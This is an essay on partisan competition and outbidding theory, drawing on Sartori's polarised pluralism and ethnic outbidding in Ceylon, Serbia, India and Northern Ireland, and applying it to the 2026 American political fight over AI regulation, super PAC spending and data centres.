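# Partisan competition and outbidding in the debate about AI risk

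## What outbidding means, and who competes over AI risk

Outbidding is competition in which rivals for the same supporters try to beat one another with ever larger promises or ever harder positions. Political scientists including Giovanni Sartori developed the idea to explain why some party systems polarize, and some episodes in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now resemble it. In June 2026, two networks of political committees, both with money from the AI industry, fought over a congressional seat in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending at $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill, and $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), had co-sponsored the same bill.

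### Defining an outbid

In its simplest form, outbidding means that parties compete by promising voters more than their rivals do. Costello's *Auction politics* describes the Irish general election of 1977, when the main opposition party, Fianna Fáil, offered unprecedented spending increases together with tax cuts. Its chief rival, Fine Gael, had proposed modest spending increases and raised them in response. Fianna Fáil won and tried to keep its promises, and the national debt grew enormously.

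Parties can also bid with positions. Zuber (2013), in *Beyond outbidding?*, studied parties in Serbia that seek the votes of one ethnic minority. By Zuber's definition, a new party outbids if it makes a more radical demand than the largest established party courting the same minority. An established party outbids if it goes further than its own earlier demand, for instance from cultural to territorial autonomy. Zuber calls it static bidding when a party keeps its appeal and its position unchanged, however radical that position is.

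Outbidding is therefore relative, and an extreme claim about AI is not an outbid merely because it is extreme. The rivals must also want the same people's support, but they need not be parties. The political scientists Kydd and Walter apply the term to armed groups that use violence to convince the public that they are more resolute than their competitors. This wider use matters for AI because many of the competitors are companies, campaign groups and commentators who never stand for office.

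Zuber classifies parties by what they demand and leaves the cause for separate study. With AI, the cause has to be part of the definition because the technology keeps changing. Someone who demands stricter rules than a year ago may have seen what newer systems can do. So a claim about AI risk counts as an outbid only if the speaker strengthened it in response to a rival's claim, not to new evidence about AI. A politician who hardens a position because voters have already moved is not outbidding either. The test also applies to claims that the risks are small, since a speaker can outdo a rival in reassurance as well as in alarm.

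A dispute in New York shows how the test works. By August 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul had ordered a one-year pause on new data centres, the first such measure by any state. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had previously argued for a three-year pause, was working to extend it. Gonzalez's demand is larger than Hochul's, but it is also older, so Hochul's order cannot explain it and it counts as static bidding. Hochul's order is harder to classify. According to Axios, she had briefly sounded much like President Trump on the subject, and the order went further. Pressure from Gonzalez could explain the move, and so could public anger about data centres. Without evidence of which it was, the order is only a possible outbid.

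The Manhattan race raises a different difficulty, because rivals who spend more and more against each other are not necessarily making larger claims about AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the network opposing Bores, began in August 2025, and that Public First, the network supporting him, followed some months later to counter it. Each side spent in reaction to the other, but they were pulling candidates in opposite directions, and Bores described the contest to Newsday as "one ideology versus another".

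An observer cannot infer outbidding from how heated a debate is. *Tug of War* makes this point with a formal model of the rival Palestinian groups Hamas and Fatah. In the model, making Hamas more able or more willing to compete increases violence overall, while the same change in Fatah discourages violence by both groups. More competition can therefore accompany more escalation, less escalation or no change, and outbidding theory is consistent with all three. The evidence has to come from particular moves, based on who spoke first, who answered and what else happened in between.

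### Belief, disagreement and the race for news

Sincere strong belief is the easiest thing to mistake for outbidding. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (2025), a December opinion article, singled out Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who had been warning about AI for years while the likely presidential candidates of his Democratic Party avoided the subject. A warning that stays equally strong for years, with few rivals competing on the issue, is unlikely to be an outbid. But a person can believe every word of a claim and still have made it stronger because a competitor was winning approval.

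Ordinary disagreement accounts for much of the rest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used large language models to sort the premises of arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82 per cent were contradictory, compared with 37 per cent of pairs on jobs.

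Those opposing speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of superintelligent AI impossible, agreed about the present state of the technology, and both treated extinction as unacceptable. They differed over how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Such differences are enough to produce sharply opposed claims without outbidding. Outbidding is still possible, since Koçak and colleagues analysed what the speakers said and made no claim about why.

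Yampolskiy may be called an amplifier because he argues publicly that the risks of AI are larger than people commonly think, and LeCun a dismisser because he argues that they are smaller. Neither term implies that the person is wrong or insincere.

A race to publish news first differs from outbidding because it rewards speed. When two reporters compete for the same readers with the same leaked memo, the first to publish wins without needing to make a bigger claim. The race becomes outbidding when the slower reporter tries to win the readers back by describing the memo as more alarming, or more reassuring, than its contents support.

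### The risks in dispute

People who argue about "AI risk" often mean different things. The gravest worry is extinction or loss of control, in which systems more capable than people might act against human interests and nobody would be able to stop them. Another is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example by developing biological weapons or making deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). Others fear that AI will take jobs or harm children who use it. Neighbours of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, object to their size, their water use and their effect on electricity prices.

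Campaigners mostly warn voters about the nearer risks of AI. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that when advocacy organisations urged a group of Democrats in 2026 to refuse support from Leading the Future, they listed rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. The list did not include extinction. Data centres were the most potent of the nearer issues, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that opposition to them helped shape key races in the congressional elections of November 2026.

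### The competing groups

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the competitors in the United States into six camps: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists (from Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again") and Pragmatists. Gage's judgments about who is winning deserve some caution, because Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, an organisation on the progressive side of American politics, and so has a stake in the competition.

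Other accounts broadly match this outline. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an academic study of AI narratives, distinguishes those who warn of existential risk, accelerationists who consider regulation premature, and critical scholars who stress present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. These groups correspond to three of Gage's camps. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the division on the right between technology figures such as Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson.

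The table below lists five of the six camps, plus the two parties, whose support most of the camps are trying to win. It omits the Pragmatists, who in Gage's account work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

| Group | What it seeks | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investors and firms that want light rules | Rapid development; one national law in place of state laws | The White House, Congress, candidates of both parties |
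| AI safety groups | Binding rules for developers of the most advanced AI | Legislators and candidates of both parties, large donors |
| AI ethics researchers | Fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use | Regulators, research funders, organisations that use AI |
| Left populists | Less power for AI companies; often a halt to new data centres | Democratic politicians and voters, trade unions |
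| Right populists | Protection of children, workers and communities from large technology firms | President Trump, Republican politicians and voters |
| Democratic Party | Votes and seats, with centrists and progressives divided over data centres | Voters, donors, unions |
| Republican Party | Votes and seats, with the White House and part of its base divided over AI | Voters, donors, industry |

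Outbidding is most likely where two groups want something from the same people, as several of these groups do. AI safety and AI ethics researchers both want attention and money for the harms they study. Many in the ethics camp argue that concern with speculative catastrophe draws talent and funding away from injuries people are suffering now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. In 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, they found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within one camp, but among authors with at least two papers, about half had work that used the vocabulary of both fields.

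On the right, the common audience is Trump and the Republican base. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by a Tea Party veteran, has protested against data centres and claims to speak for that base. But people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group has no influence in the White House. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* also describes the president as siding with the industry and some of his prominent allies as opposed. The left is also divided. In the September 2026 edition of the same field guide, *The AI Factions*, Gage notes that some left populists think data centres are the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation, and that construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring.

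In the same edition's glossary, Gage reads "safety" as referring to extinction among AI safety groups, to bias and discrimination among ethics researchers, and to child protection among Trump's populist supporters. Technology investors, in this reading, see it as a disguised attempt by established firms to capture the regulators. Two politicians who both promise "AI safety" may therefore be promising different things. A demand to halt data centres is not a higher bid than a demand to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. To call one claim an outbid of another, an observer has to show that both concern the same risk or the same remedy.

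### Primaries, super PACs and pre-emption

Three features of American politics shape this competition. The first is the primary, an election in which voters choose a party's candidate for the general election. In a district that reliably favours one party, the primary in effect decides who takes the seat. Its contestants belong to the same party and want largely the same voters, so Zuber's definition applies most directly here. General elections for Congress come every two years, and those halfway through a president's term are called midterms. In the 2026 midterms the Democrats won control of Congress while Trump was still president.

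Much of the money in these contests passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, while certain nonprofits that take part in politics can generally keep their donors' names private. The two AI networks each combine both kinds of group, with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans so that they can court both parties. The AI company Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately donated to the network.

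Pre-emption means a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. It is the main issue at stake in the fight over AI legislation, because states have passed AI laws while Congress has been deadlocked. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order on the same issue. An executive order directs the federal government and cannot repeal a state's law, but this one puts pressure on states by instructing the administration to sue those that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them, as Sanders and Schneier (2026) explain in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. A slow Congress suits Leading the Future, in Rogelberg's assessment, while a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and Public First.

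## How outbidding works between parties

Theories of party competition usually start from the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 model, in which outbidding does not help a party win. Opinions in the model lie along a single line from left to right, each voter chooses the nearest party, and the parties want to win office. With only two parties, both do best by moving towards the voter in the middle.

Suppose voters' opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with one party at 5 and the other at 7. If everyone votes for the nearer party, the first wins by 60 per cent to 40, because it gets everyone below 6, the halfway point. If the loser moves to 6, it loses by only 55 to 45. Once both stand at 5, neither can gain by moving. Political scientists call this centripetal competition because it rewards movement towards the centre of opinion, whereas centrifugal competition rewards movement away from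 it.

Whether parties converge depends on several conditions, which Evans (2002) takes from Giovanni Sartori in *In Defence of Sartori*. The voters who might switch parties have to be moderates. The parties must compete on the same ideological line, one of them must be able to come first, and neither can be so dominant that it wins election after election. If voters cluster around two distant positions, each party does better near its own cluster than in the middle, where there are few voters. Sartori expected a two-party system divided this way to split into more parties or break down, and Evans cites interwar Austria as an example of breakdown.

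The outcome also depends on which voters the parties compete for. Suppose that two rivals compete only for voters between 5 and 10, because nobody below 5 would consider either of them. A party primary can create roughly this situation. A party at 8 now beats a party at 6 by 60 to 40, since everyone above 7 is nearer to it. The loser may respond by moving outwards too, but this movement ends at 7.5, the position of the middle voter in this smaller group. A party that went on to 9 would lose to a rival at 7.5 by 65 to 35. Both parties therefore settle at 7.5, which is further from the centre of the whole electorate, and have no reason to keep moving outwards.

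### Polarised pluralism

Sartori (2021) thought that some party systems lack this stopping point. Italy was the main example in *El pluralismo polarizado en los partidos políticos europeos*, the Spanish text of a 1966 essay. The same eight parties had competed there through four parliaments since 1948. Other democracies, such as West Germany and Sweden, also had more than two parties, but their parties formed two sides that competed for the centre much as the British parties did. Sartori called such systems moderate pluralism.

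Italy, the French Fourth Republic (1946–1958) and Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933) were examples of what Sartori calls polarised pluralism. Each had at least five significant parties. Some parties on both the far left and the far right rejected the political system itself, and one party or a group of parties stood between them.

The classification depends on which parties are significant, and size is a poor guide. Sartori (1980), in *Partidos y sistemas de partidos*, the Spanish edition of a 1976 book, counts a party as significant if it has either coalition potential or blackmail potential. A party has coalition potential if a workable government majority needs it at some point. Blackmail potential, an idea adapted from Downs, is the power of a party outside government to change how the governing parties compete by threatening to take their voters.

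Italy's small Republican Party averaged about 2 per cent of the vote over 25 years but counted under the first rule, because it repeatedly decided between possible majorities. The Italian and French Communists, who won between a quarter and a third of the vote but had practically no chance of joining a government, counted under the second. A simple 5 per cent threshold, which some researchers used, counted three Italian parties and missed three others that governments had needed for their majorities.

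Of Sartori's two rules, blackmail potential is the one relevant to outbidding, because it lets a party that will never govern change the course of parties that do. It is also harder to apply, since an observer has to find governing parties that changed course because of the threat, and Sartori admitted that the direction of competition can be difficult to assess. He described both rules as ways of classifying parties after the event, not of predicting what they will do.

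Even a party with many votes may be outside the competition. Pappalardo (1996), in *From Polarized Pluralism to Moderate Pluralism*, points out that users of Sartori's rules often miss the condition that parties must interact in the same competitive space. A party that relies on the safe support of one group and cannot expand beyond it puts no pressure on its rivals, however extreme its position, because they lose no votes by ignoring it.

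### An opposition that will not have to deliver

The mechanism depends on the party in the centre. In the Italian election of 1963 the Christian Democrats won 38.2 per cent of the vote, and together with three smaller parties loyal to the constitution they held 338 of the 630 seats in the lower house. The Communists to their left and the neo-fascists and monarchists to their right could not combine to replace them, so elections could change the junior partners in government, but the Christian Democrats would stay.

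Sartori traced irresponsible opposition to this lack of alternation. An opposition behaves responsibly if it knows that it may one day have to carry out its promises. The extreme parties had no such prospect while the regime lasted. Parties that might join a coalition had only a little more reason for restraint, because they would never lead the government and the coalition's changing membership could obscure their share of responsibility.

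Outbidding follows from this. Sartori wrote that someone is always ready to offer more for less, and nobody can expose the bluff. The Spanish text uses the word *encarecimiento*, literally a raising of the price, and compares politics with a market. Besides the absence of monopoly, a market needs laws against fraud, so that nobody can sell any yellow metal as gold or plain water as medicine. Politics has to tolerate more deception than commerce does, but Sartori considered outbidding beyond some limit to be the negation of competitive politics. His concept is narrower than the general definition of outbidding, which does not require deception.

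An occupied centre also leaves other parties fewer middle voters to win. In a two-party system those voters are available, but in Italy a large party already had them. Sartori asked in 1976 about parties that see themselves, and are seen by others, as alien to the system: "why should they compete centripetally?" Ieraci quotes and then disputes this line in *Anti-System Oppositions, Political Competition and Coalition Potential in Polarized Party Systems*. The centre, meanwhile, feels threatened from both sides and tries to expand in both directions. The number of parties adds to the strain, because eight or ten parties are hard to tell apart on practical policy, so each insists on its doctrine to remain recognisable.

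### What caps a bid

A party has less to gain from outbidding its rivals if it may have to deliver, as a further illustrative calculation shows. Suppose all voters want more of some benefit. A promise of size p, between 0 and 10, is worth p to them if the party keeps it, and they multiply that value by the chance that it will. For a party that may soon govern, this chance shrinks as the promise grows. Let it be 1 − p/10, so that voters give a promise of 2 an 80 per cent chance and a promise of 8 a 20 per cent chance. The promise is then worth p × (1 − p/10), or p − p²/10, which peaks at 2.5 when p is 5. A party that promises more than 5 therefore loses support.

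A party that will never govern has no broken promises for voters to judge it by. If voters believe it half the time whatever it says, its promise is worth p/2, which rises whenever p does.

| Size of promise | Value to voters if the party may have to deliver | Value to voters if nobody will test it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

Voters prefer the party that may govern when promises are small, but the untested party when promises rise above 5. The party that may govern cannot regain its lead by promising more, because accountability makes voters believe its larger promises less.

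The result assumes that belief in the untested party stays at one half. If voters became more sceptical as its promises grew, its bids would have a ceiling too. Sartori's mechanism therefore works only if parties are free to make empty promises and voters cannot recognise them. The prospect of office also does not always restrain a party, as Fianna Fáil's promises in the 1977 Irish election showed.

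Nunnari and Zápal (2017), in *Dynamic Elections and Ideological Polarization*, present a formal model of two parties that compete in an endless series of elections. The party in office must run on the policy it has enacted, while the challenger may propose something new, so a challenger that wins is bound by its proposal at the next election. Knowing this, the challenger offers a policy closer to the voter's ideal than it needs to win. This makes the voter harder to please next time, which leaves the other party less room to return to office with a policy far from that ideal.

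In this model, voters can benefit when the parties disagree more. Nunnari and Zápal distinguish antagonism, the distance between the two parties, from extremism, the distance between each party and the voter. When politics concerns two issues, the parties can move further apart without moving further from the voter. Policy then becomes more moderate, because each party has more to fear from what the other would do in office. If extremism increases instead, the voter likes the resulting policy less. On a single issue, the two distances grow together, and the incentive to moderate does not strengthen as the parties separate.

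The parties in the model take turns in office, unlike the Christian Democrats and the Communists. The two main American parties also alternate, so Sartori's reason for expecting irresponsible opposition applies to them only weakly, on AI as on other subjects. It may apply more strongly for short periods. A congressional majority facing a president of the other party can pass a bill it expects to be vetoed, so for the time being it will not have to live with the law. Campaign groups and companies never have to govern.

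### Whether extreme parties gain by moving outwards

Ieraci doubts that even parties with no prospect of office gain from centrifugal competition. Ieraci's model has seven parties on a line, with some boundaries that strongly committed voters will not cross. If the party furthest to the left moves further left, it keeps only the loyal supporters it would have kept anyway. It wins no new votes and loses some, because voters who had been undecided between it and its more moderate neighbour are now closer to the neighbour.

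The voters who can be won over have weak party loyalties and are nearer the middle. In Ieraci's account, the extreme parties therefore move towards the centre, the moderate parties next to them move outwards to keep their voters, and the centre comes under pressure from both sides. The governing parties may still end up further apart, even though the first move was towards the centre.

This conclusion is compatible with the calculation about untested promises because the two concern different kinds of bid. A party that hardens a position loses the people who wanted less, while one that promises more of something everyone wants loses only those who stop believing it. Open-ended escalation is therefore more plausible with promises than with positions. In the debate about AI, a demand for stricter rules is a position, since some voters will think it excessive. An assurance that AI will make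 everyone richer, or that strict rules would cost nothing, is closer to a promise.

Sartori also rejected the idea that outbidding escalates without end. In *Il pluralismo polarizzato* (1982), a reply to critics, he pointed out that his 1966 essay had called the centrifugal tendency only probable and had allowed for movement towards the centre. As Evans summarises the later view, parties outbid one another for as long as their leaders expect to gain by it. After that, the distance between the parties remains large but stops growing, and leaders can even reduce it. In the late 1970s, the Italian Communists moved towards the governing parties in the hope of sharing power, and accepted that they might lose their most radical voters.

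### Measuring polarisation

Polarisation can therefore mean a distance that already exists or a process that increases it, and a system may have the first without the second. To measure the distance, Sartori and Giacomo Sani used surveys from the mid-1970s in which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (far left) to 10 (far right). They took the average position of each party's supporters, found the gap between the two outermost parties, and divided it by 9, the largest gap possible. In Italy, Communist supporters averaged 2.5 and neo-fascist supporters 8.3, a gap of 5.8, which gives a score of 0.64.

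Sartori reported the same score for Finland, 0.57 for France, 0.31 for Britain, 0.28 for West Germany and 0.08 for the United States. The American figure is a poor guide to the present, since Nunnari and Zápal cite strong evidence that the parties in Congress have moved steadily apart since the 1970s.

Another common index takes account of how many votes each party wins. Its formula is

Σ f(x − x̄)²

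where f is a party's share of the vote, x is its position and x̄ is the average position. For each party, one squares the distance from the average and multiplies by the vote share, and then adds up the results.

Evans compares two imaginary systems on a scale that runs to 100. In the first, two parties with half the vote each stand at 30 and 70. Both are 20 points from the average of 50, so the index is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 400 = 400. In the second, five parties stand at 10, 45, 50, 55 and 90, with 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10 per cent of the vote. The two outermost parties contribute 0.1 × 1,600 = 160 each, their neighbours contribute 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 each, and the centre party contributes nothing, for a total of 332.5 (Evans prints 345).

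By this index the two-party system is more polarised, although its parties are 40 points apart and the extremes of the other system are 80 apart. A measure based on the outermost parties, such as Sani and Sartori's, would reverse the order. The weighted index is also sensitive to small shifts in votes. If the parties at 45 and 55 each lost five percentage points of the vote to their extreme neighbours, the score would rise from 332.5 to 490 without any party changing its position.

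### The dispute over the evidence

The choice of index mattered in 1998, when the political scientist Paul Pennings tested Sartori's classification against data from the 1950s to the 1980s. According to Evans, Pennings found that the systems Sartori classed as polarised scored lowest on the weighted index, while systems with one long-dominant party generally scored highest. Pennings also found that polarisation had increased since the 1960s in two-party and moderate multiparty systems, where Sartori expected convergence.

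Pennings also examined volatility, the share of the vote that changes hands between elections (half the sum of all parties' gains and losses). He assumed that Sartori's theory implied high volatility in polarised systems, but found that volatility had fallen there and risen in systems with a dominant party. Sartori's expectations about how long governments last and why they end did fit the data.

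Evans replied that much of this tested claims Sartori had not made. The group with a dominant party contained only Norway and Sweden, which Sartori had left off the scale from low to high ideological distance. He had also suggested that both might soon leave the category. On polarisation, Evans objected that the weighted index mixes up votes and distance, as the imaginary systems show, and that left–right scales cannot show when the political spectrum itself has widened. Researchers will place a Communist party at 1 or 2 out of 10 whether it wants to overthrow the constitution or has largely accepted it.

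Evans argued that Sartori's theory concerns the direction in which votes move and does not predict how many move, so the relevant question is whether the governing centre loses support. Evans therefore examined total volatility alongside the vote share of the "core" parties, those that regularly took part in government.

| Country and elections | Total volatility (%) | Core parties' share of the vote (%) |
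|---|---|---|
| France, 1945–46 to 1956 | 5.4 and 6.0, then 20.0 in 1951 and 20.2 in 1956 | 60.9 at the start, 36.2 in 1951, 41.5 in 1956 |
| Italy, 1948 to 1983 | 23.0 at first, 14.1 in 1953, then between 5.2 and 9.1 | 48.5 at the start, 40.1 in 1953, 32.9 in 1983 |
| Finland, 1948 to 1983 | Between 3.1 and 14.6, with the peak in 1970 | 62.1 at the start, 65.2 in 1954, 49.2 in 1983 |

The centre lost ground in bursts in all three countries, although volatility followed no common pattern. Finland's core parties dropped by 6.3 points in 1958 and by 8.8 in 1970, partly recovering in between. Governments in Finland and Italy responded by adding partners until each country had five-party coalitions. In France, the centre appeared to recover in 1956, partly because Gaullists had joined the governing side.

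French data on vote shifts also support Evans. In 1956, 20.2 per cent of the vote changed hands, but only 0.3 points of that crossed between the left and the right. In 1981, under the Fifth Republic and a more moderate party system, 13.5 per cent changed hands and 6.3 points crossed. Votes in the earlier system moved mostly between neighbouring parties on the same side, as Sartori's theory would predict if parties were competing on the two flanks and leaving the centre alone.

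Evans's criticism of the index is convincing, and so is the distinction between the direction of competition and its intensity. The figures for core parties support the theory less strongly. Governing parties lose votes for many reasons, including recessions and scandals, so a falling share does not show that anyone promised more. Sartori also went further in 1976 than the defence suggests, when he described the system's characteristic trend as "the enfeeblement of the center, a persistent loss of votes".

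Evans concedes part of this and proposes amending the theory to say that centrifugal competition weakens the centre only where enough voters are willing to change parties. The amendment makes the theory more accurate but harder to refute, because an analyst can attribute any stable centre to loyal voters. To test the amended theory, researchers would have to measure voters' loyalty before they know whether the centre is stable.

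Italy, Sartori's main case, fits the later version of the theory better than the earlier one. The Christian Democrats lost more than eight points in 1953, but their vote share stayed between 38.3 and 39.1 per cent from 1963 to 1979. The parties also remained far apart. A study by Robert Putnam and colleagues, which Sartori cited in reply to his critics, found that Italian voters' left–right positions hardly changed between 1968 and 1981, although political leaders moved closer together. Pasquino (2020) dates polarised pluralism in Italy from 1946 to 1992, so the system lasted more than four decades, during which the opposition could promise freely and nobody could replace the centre.

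## When outbidding fails to happen

Political scientists have tested the idea of outbidding most thoroughly on ethnic parties, which claim to champion one group and exclude everyone else from their appeal. Early theorists considered outbidding between such parties almost inevitable. Later researchers found many parties that moderated or looked for votes elsewhere, and these exceptions help identify the conditions outbidding needs.

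### The ethnic outbidding thesis

Rabushka and Shepsle first stated the outbidding thesis in full in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), and Donald Horowitz added a more psychological version in a 1985 book. The thesis has four premises. Voters support only parties of their own ethnic group, so a party can't win votes from another group. One ethnic question, such as the official language, matters more than any other. At least two parties compete within a group. Finally, a party that compromises with the other group can be accused of betrayal by a rival that has refused to.

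The theory also assumes that the groups want incompatible things. As Zuber explains in *Is Federalism Conducive to Ethnic Outbidding?* (2021), community A prefers one alternative, while community B prefers another that it believes rules out the first. The stakes are also high. Horowitz (1993) observed that ethnic boundaries appear unalterable, so "being in and being out may quickly come to look permanent".

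Competing for the support of only one group would not by itself make rivals escalate endlessly, because they should still settle at the position of the group's middle voter. The thesis rules this out by assuming that all members of the group want the same thing and will not compromise on it. A rival who takes a harder position then loses no supporters, because doing so is like promising more of something everyone wants.

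In the study of Serbia, Zuber rejects that assumption, citing the political scientist Henry Hale's review of social psychology research. Hale argues that people use ethnic identity to make sense of a complicated world before they form particular political interests. Belonging to a minority does not by itself make someone prefer a separate state to, say, schools in the minority's language. If members of a group disagree about such goals, the most radical party will not necessarily win.

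### Ceylon's language election

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, is one of Rabushka and Shepsle's main examples. About 70 per cent of its people were Sinhalese and 23 per cent were Tamil. Half of the Tamils came from families who had moved from India to work on the tea estates, and a citizenship law took the vote from most of them soon after independence in 1948. English was still the language of government jobs, and a popular movement wanted to replace it with *swabhasha*, the people's own languages. The slogan was usefully vague, because Sinhalese voters could take it to mean Sinhalese alone, while Tamils could take it to mean both Sinhalese and Tamil.

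Rabushka and Shepsle compare such a slogan to a lottery. A voter who wants Sinhalese alone, and thinks *swabhasha* has an even chance of meaning that, prefers a plain promise of Sinhalese alone to the gamble. A politician who makes that promise loses Tamil votes but can win without them because the Sinhalese majority is so large.

In Ceylon's 1956 election, S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike outbid the governing United National Party on language. He had resigned from the cabinet in 1951, and his party accused the governing party of delay on the issue. By 1956 he led an opposition coalition that demanded Sinhalese as the only official language. The United National Party then adopted the same policy but said the change would take two to three years. Bandaranaike promised it within 48 hours. His coalition won 51 of the 95 seats, and the governing party kept eight.

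The order of events makes this a strong case of outbidding. Both parties sought Sinhalese votes on the same issue, and the governing party hardened its position after its rival had. Adopting a similar position did not save the governing party, because many voters doubted its sincerity. Its prime minister had hinted that English would keep a place, and the party had told Tamils that they could keep using their language in the north and east.

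Bandaranaike's promise was also easy to keep. Parliament could pass a language law quickly, and most of the people it would disadvantage were not his voters. Sartori thought accountability restrained parties with a prospect of office, but it did little to deter Bandaranaike from making a promise that his government could keep.

The greater harm came later. The new government had planned to allow some "reasonable use of Tamil" but dropped the provisions under pressure from its own extremists. When Bandaranaike agreed to let Tamils use their language for administration in the north and east, uncompromising Sinhalese denounced the pact. Hundreds of people died in the violence that followed. No party won a majority in the election of March 1960, yet neither large Sinhalese party could accept the main Tamil party's terms without losing its own less compromising members.

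The same parties behaved differently in the 1965 campaign, when arguments about the economy and the government's allegedly dictatorial conduct displaced the language issue. The United National Party won the most seats and governed with Tamil support. A Tamil joined the cabinet for the first time since 1956. The new opposition soon returned to communal themes, hoping to split the government's Sinhalese and Tamil supporters.

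Rabushka and Shepsle held that moderation on an ethnic issue could work when ethnicity was not salient. But the Ceylonese opposition had a strong incentive to make it salient again. A pause in outbidding is fragile if a losing party can end it by drawing voters' attention back to the issue.

### More than one dimension

Chandra (2005), in *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability*, argues that moderation can last longer than a lull between elections when voters have several ethnic identities. Outbidding theories assume that only one identity counts in politics. In India a voter has a religion, a language, a caste and a region, and opponents on one of these may be allies on another.

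For example, in a hypothetical electorate of 100 people, 60 belong to the larger religion and 60 speak the larger language, in the combinations below.

| | Larger language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Larger religion | 36 | 24 |
| Smaller religion | 24 | 16 |

If only religion counts, the 60 people in the top row form a permanent majority, and parties within it can ignore everyone else. If language counts as well, the 60 people in the left column could form a different majority. A party that attacks the smaller religion gives up 24 possible partners in that second majority. Its supporters who speak the smaller language also have reason to be careful, because they could be in the minority next time.

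Chandra claims that outbidding can be reversed in this way if institutions encourage people to organise around several identities. Institutions in the former Yugoslavia, by contrast, favoured a single identity. If Chandra is right, the danger to democracy comes from the rules of politics rather than from ethnic divisions themselves. India disproves the claim that ethnic parties always destroy democratic competition. But it is one country, and Chandra calls it anomalous, so it cannot show how often such institutions reverse outbidding.

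In *Ethnic Outbidding and Nested Competition*, Zuber and Szöcsik (2015) tested a related claim more widely, using experts' ratings of 83 ethnic minority parties in 22 European democracies in 2011. Minority parties were more moderate, relative to the average in their party system, where economic issues were more important to party competition. This is consistent with Chandra's argument, although a survey from a single year cannot show parties changing course.

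Their results on closed audiences were mixed. Minority parties tended to be more extreme where voters divided more strictly along ethnic lines, but the effect was not statistically significant in every model. In most models, the parties were more moderate where the party system itself divided more strictly along those lines, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps a party that is sure of its group's votes has less need to take more extreme positions, but the ratings are not enough to tell.

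Most ethnic parties also compete outside their own group. Zuber (2012), in *Ethnic party competition beyond the segmented market*, calls this nested competition because the contest within a minority is part of a larger one with parties that seek votes from everybody. A moderate position that looks like a mistake in the smaller contest may still be the best choice for a party competing in both.

Serbia was a favorable case for the outbidding thesis, because the Milošević regime had repressed minorities until 2000 and Serbian nationalism was still a strong electoral force in 2008. But Zuber interviewed 18 politicians and other prominent members of the Hungarian and Bosniak minorities in 2010 and found that parties followed different strategies under the same national institutions. Some kept their positions or appealed to voters outside their group. The two largest Bosniak parties were rivals,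 yet both supported the governing coalition and each had a minister in it. Zuber suggests that strategy depends partly on whether a party mainly wants office or particular policies.

Zuber found moderation only in some forms. No party in the study softened its demands while continuing to appeal only to its own minority. The best-known examples of that strategy come from Northern Ireland.

### Power-sharing in Northern Ireland

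Northern Ireland has two blocs of parties, each drawing almost all its votes from one community. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. The 1998 peace agreement created an elected Assembly and a government in which both communities share power.

Parties receive ministries by a formula. At each turn, officials divide each party's seats by one more than the number of ministries it already holds, and the party with the highest result chooses next. If one party has 30 seats and another has 20, the larger party chooses first. Its figure then falls to 15, so the smaller party chooses second. A hard-line party can therefore enter government without persuading its opponents to choose it as a partner.

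Critics feared that these rules would encourage outbidding, because each community would want its toughest party to represent it. The next few years seemed to prove them right. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) overtook the more moderate Ulster Unionist Party among unionists, and Sinn Féin, long associated with the Irish Republican Army's armed campaign, overtook the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) among nationalists.

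Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009), in *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable*, examined election results, who had switched parties, and what people in each community thought about the main political issues. Many voters had moved directly from the moderate parties to the hard-line ones. But the two communities' opinions had moved closer together, when outbidding should have driven them apart.

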